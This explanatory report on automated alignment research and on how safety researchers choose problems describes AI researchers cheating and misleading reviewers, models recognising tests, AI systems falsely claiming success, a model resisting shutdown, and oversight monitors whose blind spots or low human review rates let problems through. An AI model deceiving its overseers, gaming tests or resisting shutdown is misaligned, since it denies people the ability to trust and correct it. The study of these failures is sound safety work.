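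In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. They suggest that AI systems doing research may no longer need guidance from experienced people, but the guidance in this experiment was only about how to solve a problem. People had already chosen the ten failures, the tests, and models that clearly showed the failure and had room to improve. The study therefore does not test whether an AI system can choose the right problem, which can be the harder part. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the July attack, reports that standard alignment tests did not measure most of the behaviours involved and that safety researchers had not flagged those behaviours as especially concerning.

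In the experiment closest to Carlsmith's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could only write training data, and it tested more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and it addressed only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks.

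A monitor also found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the AI researchers' blind spots. It could also read their reasoning, where they often admitted what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open.

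### The UK AI Security Institute's warning

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests partly because of a warning from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI systems doing research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

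They first say the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that a new system isn't scheming. Developers need this assessment before they use the system. The estimated risk has to be low, and the estimate has to be calibrated. If developers approve a hundred systems, each with a stated 99 percent chance of being safe, about 99 of them should be safe.

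Developers can't measure this directly without risking serious harm, so they rely on proxies, such as the system's answers in honesty tests or how well a method works on a weaker model. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the system itself.

Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgements of the result are systematically flawed. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact rules for it, but people are very good at it. Judging a scientific theory can be much harder. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory showed they didn't need it. Physicists could correct their mistake because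 they could keep testing, but developers who wrongly approve a dangerous system may not find out in time to prevent harm.

The judgement can go wrong in a single piece of research, for example if a researcher concludes that a model is honest because it passed a test that doesn't measure honesty. It can also go wrong when researchers treat correlated results as independent evidence, even if each result is sound. In either case, developers could confidently draw the wrong conclusion from a large body of careful work.

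The plan also relies on many such assessments in a row, since each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If each of ten assessments had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a system, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40 percent. If a scheming system were approved, it could also sabotage later assessments.

### Why automation could make errors harder to find

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people might find them harder to catch when an AI does the research.

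As with RLHF, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 70 of the obvious errors, reviewers find 11 and miss 19. The errors they find have fallen by 85 percent, but the ones they miss have fallen by only about a quarter, so the research has improved much less than it seems to have. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the pressure to look right could also make the remaining errors steadily harder to spot.

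AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An AI system doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test would learn what was being tested. That mistake is easy to see once somebody mentions it, but models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model could also recognise a test from wording that looks innocent to a human reviewer.

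Copies of one model share their training and weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement between two copies of Claude is therefore weaker evidence that a conclusion is right than agreement between two human teams, who have far less in common even if they read the same textbooks.

AI systems that do research can also produce more work than people have time to read. Reviewers may then hurry and be less likely to notice when hundreds of results depend on one assumption. They could ask an AI system to pick out the most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice.

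Finally, a method for aligning a superintelligence may rest on an argument that no human can follow, perhaps because it uses concepts people don't have. A human reviewer could not find a mistake in such an argument even with unlimited time.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues mention that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. Those figures show that AI systems make serious errors under pressure, but people caught these errors, and the paper acknowledges that people catch many current ones. Nobody has yet measured whether expert reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research of the same quality. The unfamiliarity of AI mistakes might even help, since a person and an AI system with different blind spots could catch more mistakes together than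 two people would.

The concern about volume is easier to document. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them, which is roughly one in a million of all the records, or fewer. The monitors mostly look for harmful behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how carefully Anthropic's staff check research before relying on it. The paper also found that people still set the companies' overall research directions and make the important decisions about releasing models, and the Institute's warning applies most strongly if that changes.

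### What the two sides disagree about

Carlsmith and the Institute agree on much. Neither thinks human approval shows that research is correct. Carlsmith also says that any argument for the safety of an AI researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. Both hope to use AI to improve people's judgement, or to train systems on tasks people can judge so that the systems do well on tasks people can't.

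They disagree about how much of the work people can check. Carlsmith thinks interpreting an experiment on a model is much like interpreting one in biology, which scientists have a good record of doing. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine experiments contain hidden judgements. For example, an AI system that searches a model for faults has to decide which faults to look for, what situations might reveal them and whether an ambiguous answer counts. A person who checks only its code and statistics won't see that it looked for the wrong thing.

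The most important premise, however, is that success on questions with known answers is good evidence about questions without them. Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn a great deal about this by studying how models generalise. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to a task without being able to judge performance on it. For example, developers might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the system will have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

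They disagree partly because they have different targets. Carlsmith wants a research system about as good as the best human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with assessments that must eventually cover superintelligence. Carlsmith's premise is more plausible for his target, because a small step beyond what people can judge is less likely to bring surprises than a large one. He compares judging research to judging an alibi. A detective may believe a long, consistent story because an ordinary suspect could hardly have made it up, but the same story would be weak evidence if it came from a superintelligence that could have invented it.

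The clearest published response to the Institute came from Chen and colleagues. The first version of their study said that their work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. But people had to decide that the benchmark measured the right thing, so the work still relied on human judgement at an earlier stage. The revised version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, no longer calls the benchmark objective and says that the results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues are therefore describing an exception to the Institute's argument that the Institute could accept.

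Geoffrey Irving, one of the Institute's four authors, has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him about it. He thinks that the companies' plans might work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that resemble Carlsmith's. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work in a field where experts know the answers, or an AI system could continue a real research project that people finished after the system's training data ends. A good oversight method should make the non-experts agree with the experts much more often, even when the AI is arguing for a wrong answer. Testing wrong answers matters because a method that makes people trust the AI more in every case would look successful whenever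 the AI was right.

A second team could plant errors in a large collection of papers, choosing errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. The reviewers would then look for the errors and estimate how many they had missed. If they regularly believed they had found nearly all of them when they had found only half, developers would know not to trust a review that reports no errors.

AI systems that do research would also have to show that they can combine evidence without counting the same assumption more than once. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well they predict events that tend to happen together. Existing forms of debate don't solve this problem, because they break a claim into steps that follow from each other, whereas a safety assessment has to weigh correlated evidence. An AI system could also condense hundreds of papers into a few new experiments that people could examine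 properly. Developers could score these experiments by how well another system predicts the original findings from them, but an error shared by the original papers would remain.

The most direct test would be to ask AI researchers for a complete safety assessment of a model secretly trained to be misaligned. This would be hard even now. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such a model, Hacker-Opus, from the ones Anthropic had released. If AI researchers could reliably tell them apart, and gave sensible probabilities when unsure, Carlsmith's premise would look much stronger. Developers would still have to decide whether the same assessment would catch a misaligned system more capable than its assessors.

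AI systems that do research can be useful before anyone has settled this, because evidence of danger is often easier to check than evidence of safety. If a system finds a prompt that makes a model sabotage its work, a person can run the prompt and see whether it does, but if the system reports that no such prompt exists, the person has to trust its search.

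## How should a researcher choose a problem under this uncertainty?

Some computer scientists have argued that nobody should choose a problem in long-term AI safety yet. Michael Littman, a machine learning researcher at Brown University, said in 2015 that it was futile to study AGI safety seriously before people understood AGI. He compared it to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023).

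### Is it too early to start?

In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017), Jeff Kaufman summarises a longer version of the objection. Littman thought AGI was still many breakthroughs away. He worried that safety researchers were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested against the world. He argued that this probably wasn't progress, since nobody could tell whether it was. He liked the problem of specifying what people want from an AI system and worked on it himself, but only because a solution would be useful straight away.

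In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (jefftk, 2017), Kaufman had the impression that most machine learning researchers agreed with Littman. He guessed that they differed from the others mainly over how far away AGI was, but a week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (jefftk, 2017), he reported that this guess was wrong. Littman found it hard to imagine that AGI might need only more engineering. Even if that were true, he doubted that losing control of AI would be among the most urgent problems.

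Littman's complaint that safety researchers had no real systems to study is much weaker in 2026, because they can now study general-purpose systems that cheat, recognise tests and break into computers. His complaint about untested deductions still applies to systems whose work people can't check. He doubted that publications on AI safety were progress, so Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy don't refute him by pointing out how many there are.

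A better reply is that people knew some useful things about car crashes before there were cars. Carriage passengers knew that they kept moving when the carriage stopped suddenly. MIRI conceded in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without a working design, so it looked for problems of this kind, which almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. That generality is another assumption, however, as the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers showed.

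Littman's last step also needs more argument. If nobody can tell whether some work is progress, a funder should consider it unlikely to succeed. But work that will probably fail can still be worth doing if success would matter enough. He might reply that the same work would be more likely to succeed later.

### When is the work worth most?

The philosopher Toby Ord partly agreed with that reply. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), he imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover afterwards that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. People see a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so they are worse at choosing work that addresses it. Ord thought it quite plausible that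 specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other work is worth more if people do it early. If a field is training specialists for the wrong problem, the sooner someone finds out, the fewer careers it wastes. People who gain skills or influence early can use them for longer, and an hour spent recruiting may produce a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

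He concluded that people should leave most direct research on specific risks for later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, reveal which parts of it to work on, or persuade academics to take it seriously.

When Ord was writing, the median expert in a recent survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in March 2026, he put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The definitions differ, but the dates are only two years apart, and the time remaining has fallen from 26 years to 12. This weakens the argument for recruiting first. A field growing by 20 percent a year would grow about 114-fold in 26 years, but only about ninefold in 12.

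Researchers also see the threat more clearly than they did. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (jefftk, 2017), Kaufman leaned towards thinking that most safety research would be easier, and more likely to be relevant, if done later. But he said that if human-level AI was not far off, it was very important to understand current systems and get them to do what people want. By his reasoning, the case for doing direct research now is much stronger than it was then.

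Ord warns against planning for a single date. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80 percent interval runs from three years to a hundred. A project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results, and would otherwise be someone's best, is still their best about half the time given the deadline. But he also expects more people to work on AI safety later, so each person who does direct work now probably adds more than they would later. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he favours a collection of projects that would remain useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

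### A choice over ten years

A researcher can put judgements like these into a small calculation. Suppose she has ten years and two options. Her speculative project would produce 2 units of value a year if its main assumption is true, which she thinks is 15 percent likely, and nothing if it is false. Applied work would produce 0.25 units a year for certain. The expected totals are:

speculative: 10 × 2 × 0.15 = 3.0

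applied: 10 × 0.25 = 2.5

The speculative project is slightly better. But she could spend the first year testing the assumption, using a test that is right 80 percent of the time whether the assumption is true or false. She would produce nothing that year and have nine years left.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Chance that the assumption is true | Nine years of speculative work | Nine years of applied work |
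|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29% | 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41% | 7.45 | 2.25 |
| Unfavourable | 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 71% | 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 4% | 0.76 | 2.25 |

She should do speculative work after a favourable result and applied work after an unfavourable one. Her expected total is then 0.29 × 7.45 + 0.71 × 2.25, or about 3.76. The test takes a year, but it usually saves her from spending nine more on a false assumption.

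If the test is no better than chance, the assumption is still 15 percent likely after she runs it. She then does nine years of speculative work and expects 9 × 2 × 0.15 = 2.7 units, less than if she had skipped the test. If she mistakes the test for a good one and acts on its result, she expects even less, about 2.48 units. The test is worth a year only if it is right more than about 62 percent of the time.

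Nobody can measure most of these inputs. To know that the assumption is 15 percent likely, she would need a record of how often similar assumptions turned out to be true. To know that her test is right 80 percent of the time, she would need results from trying it on assumptions already known to be true or false. The 2 units stand for harm prevented in systems that don't exist, and she can only guess how they compare with the benefits of applied work. The certainty that applied work will produce value is also an assumption of the example. If that work is meant to help with later systems, its value depends on whether the results transfer to them.

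The calculation is still useful, because some conclusions hold even when the inputs change a lot. If everything else stays the same, the test is worth a year whenever she thinks the assumption is between about 5 and 26 percent likely. She therefore doesn't have to settle whether the probability is 10 or 20 percent, although without a test that difference would determine which project she should choose. The deadline matters more. If she has only three years, testing first lowers her expected total from 0.90 to about 0.84, because too little time remains to use what she learns.

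### Spreading the risk across a field

Although the speculative researcher achieves 3.0 units on average, there is an 85 percent chance that they achieve nothing in ten years. A field can tolerate that risk more easily than a person can. If ten researchers each choose a speculative project, and the projects rest on independent assumptions, the chance that at least one assumption is true is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. If all ten projects rest on the same assumption, the chance is still 15 percent. The expected total is 30 units either way, so a funder who looks only at averages will miss this difference, which matters a great deal if one success would be enough. Even if Wentworth is right that most of the danger lies where trial and error fails, the field can divide its effort among different ideas about how trial and error fails.

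The same reasoning applies to safety techniques that developers use together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time, where any one of the ten is enough to keep people safe. If the ten fail independently, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, it is 10 percent, the same as with only one of them. If there is a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the probability of disaster is at least 1 percent, however reliable they are the rest of the time.

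Dung and Mai considered seven techniques to find out how much they have in common. Three of them, RLHF, debate and weak-to-strong training (in which a weak supervisor trains a more capable model), appeared earlier in this report. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is like RLHF, but another AI judges the outputs by written principles. Representation engineering alters the activations that stand for a concept, much as Anthropic did to suppress evaluation awareness. A "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train those systems on the combined result.

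They asked how each technique would fare under seven conditions: safety requires large sacrifices that developers won't make; AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps; models learn to deceive early in training; AI systems collude; something triggers emergent misalignment; judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it; and models generalise good behaviour from training in dangerous ways.

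| Technique | Costly safety | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| RLAIF | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
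| Debate | unclear | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | may fail | holds | holds | holds | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | may fail |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that developers can most easily add to today's models, share nearly all their weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look much better, but companies have a strong incentive not to use them because they would probably produce less capable systems or cost far more. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

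They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering. If both worked as described in the table, together they would cover every condition except bad generalisation. That is optimistic, because nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading model, and the table is based on the assumption that researchers can find the right activations in a system of any ability. Anthropic could not be sure it had found them even in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

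Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument and call them highly uncertain. Some are also inconsistent. In their table, they treat deception and collusion as not being problems for iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The table is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a ranking.

When choosing what to work on, a researcher can still consider whether a new technique would fail in the same cases as existing protections. Suppose the existing protections all fail together 10 percent of the time. A new technique that fails 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, would reduce the risk of everything failing to 4 percent. One that fails only 10 percent of the time, but in exactly the same cases as the others, would leave the risk at 10 percent. The less reliable technique is more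 useful here, although it would look worse when each technique is tested alone.

### When the work may do harm

Some safety research may make the danger worse, most obviously by helping companies build more capable AI before anyone can align it. The example so far has left this out by assuming that a project can at worst achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the applied work in the example does 0.25 units of harm a year instead of 0.25 units of good. Its expected value over ten years falls from 2.5 to 0.5. If the chance of harm is above 50 percent, the expected value is negative, and working harder increases the expected harm.

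RLHF shows why it can be hard to tell whether safety research does more good than harm. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, but it also makes models more useful and therefore more profitable. The harm may outweigh the good if RLHF drew investment into AI and brought dangerous systems closer. But if companies would have found something similar a few months later, both effects are small. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe how AI would have developed since 2017 without RLHF.

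*What Just Happened*, a retrospective of AI alignment, takes the pessimistic view of the whole field. Its author says in the comments that the field explicitly aimed to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but did much more for capabilities. One commenter replied that capabilities were simply easier to advance, and that anyone who drew attention to AGI would inevitably cause some people to race towards it, so there may have been no better option. Another asked what would have happened if nobody had publicly attempted alignment. A third thought it was good that a company as worried about AI takeover as Anthropic existed, even though capabilities had advanced faster as a result. These disagreements are mostly about what would have happened if the field had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

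Theoretical work isn't safe by default either. The retrospective credits MIRI with a plan that would do little damage if it failed, because MIRI tried to understand agents before spending a lot of money and computing power. But a commenter pointed out that if researchers discovered a powerful theory of intelligence, people could also use it to build more capable systems. The writer replied that he had intuitions about why such work helps alignment more, but still had to explain them. Until somebody does, we can't rule out that abstract research has been harmless mainly because it hasn't succeeded.

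It is sometimes clearer whether a project would do more harm than good. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that research could be among the most harmful ever conducted if it made AI systems considerably more capable by letting them reason in ways people can't read. Many of the experiments described earlier depended on reading a model's reasoning, as did DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown. A researcher can turn down a project that would make AI reasoning unreadable in this way without precisely estimating its effects.

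For most projects, a researcher can at least ask who would use a successful result first, and for what. She can share a worrying result with a few people instead of publishing it, but then others can't learn from her mistakes. She also gets little credit for caution, because nobody can see the harm that publishing would have done.

### Checks to make before starting

Even if a researcher can't measure whether she has chosen the right problem, she can make a bad choice easier to notice. She can start by writing down the project's most important assumption and a result that would count against it. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar jailbreaks is a good example, except that the team later doubted its reason for expecting the autoencoders to perform best. So it also helps to write down why the result would count against the assumption. If nobody can think of such a result,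 the researcher should treat her 15 percent as a guess that ten years of work may never correct.

She also needs a date on which to decide whether to continue. Without one, she can keep postponing the decision to finish another experiment. DeepMind's two-week limit suits open-ended exploration, whereas a theoretical project may need a year or more. It is best to decide in advance what result would make her stop, because by the decision date she will have friends, publications and perhaps a job that depend on her continuing. In the ten-year example, a researcher who runs the good test but does speculative work regardless of the result can expect 2.7 units, the same as if the test had been worthless.

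Finally, she can ask what the work would be worth if the assumption were false. If her speculative project produced even 0.1 units a year in that case, perhaps because it taught her skills or left behind useful software, its expected total would rise from 3.0 to 3.85, a slightly larger gain than she would get from adding the test. Ord gives a similar reason for building up skills, money and influence, which people can redirect when they learn that they were wrong about the risk. Kaufman noted that making current systems safer is generally good machine learning research anyway, so training people to do it wastes little even if the long-term argument fails. She can take this check too far, because if a project is useful under every assumption, companies may pay for it without any help from safety researchers.

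### How researchers have chosen

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, looked for problems where he could find out if he was wrong. Filan (2023), who interviewed him for a podcast, describes him as spending a year at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a set of slides from May 2023, Aaronson (2023) says that scientific progress generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you’re wrong". He thought alignment had lacked both until very recently, and advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever they were worried about.

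At OpenAI, Aaronson worked on watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical signal to a model's text so that people can later prove where it came from, and he got feedback quickly. A student could break up the signal by asking the model to put the word "pineapple" between every two words of an essay and then deleting the pineapples. Aaronson suggested countering this by applying the method to single words instead of runs of five, but a student could still have the model write the essay in Spanish and then translate it.

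Aaronson also wanted to make a more distant worry, deceptive alignment, precise enough to study mathematically. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue". In the same way, a model that has passed every honesty test may be honest, or may be honest only until some later occasion. Aaronson treats grue as a much simpler relative of deceptive alignment, and suspects that the solution lies in how training favours sparse explanations. A proof could show that he was wrong about grue, but he would need a separate argument that the same solution works for a model that is trying to deceive people.

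Aaronson says that people might as well work on tractable problems even if the pessimists are right, and asks what agenda would be better. That is a fair challenge to anyone who has no alternative to suggest. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the tractable work also advances AI capabilities, or who has a speculative idea that nobody else will pursue.

When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, he believed that most of the technical safety research he would have wanted to do was better done inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he calls this "a bad take". Some research does require a company's largest models, but he thinks people who work at these companies easily come to believe that this is the research that matters. He also blames company culture and some groupthink for the narrow range of strategies they pursue. He planned for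 his new organisation to pursue several different approaches to alignment, because he didn't think any one of them was very likely to work.

Other researchers keep doing abstract work without claiming that it will help. One early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on the retrospective, sees little connection between the field and aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing. He calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", says he just loves doing it, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves money, a decision that such candor makes easier.

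People also leave for reasons that have little to do with feedback. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes four years of trying to become an independent alignment researcher, with funding for nine months of that time. It calls funding the main requirement, because funding makes everything else possible, and urges others to stay. Wentworth fears that the field loses people who understand how hard their problem is. But the field also loses people who run out of money, so the number who give up on a problem is weak evidence about whether it was the right one.
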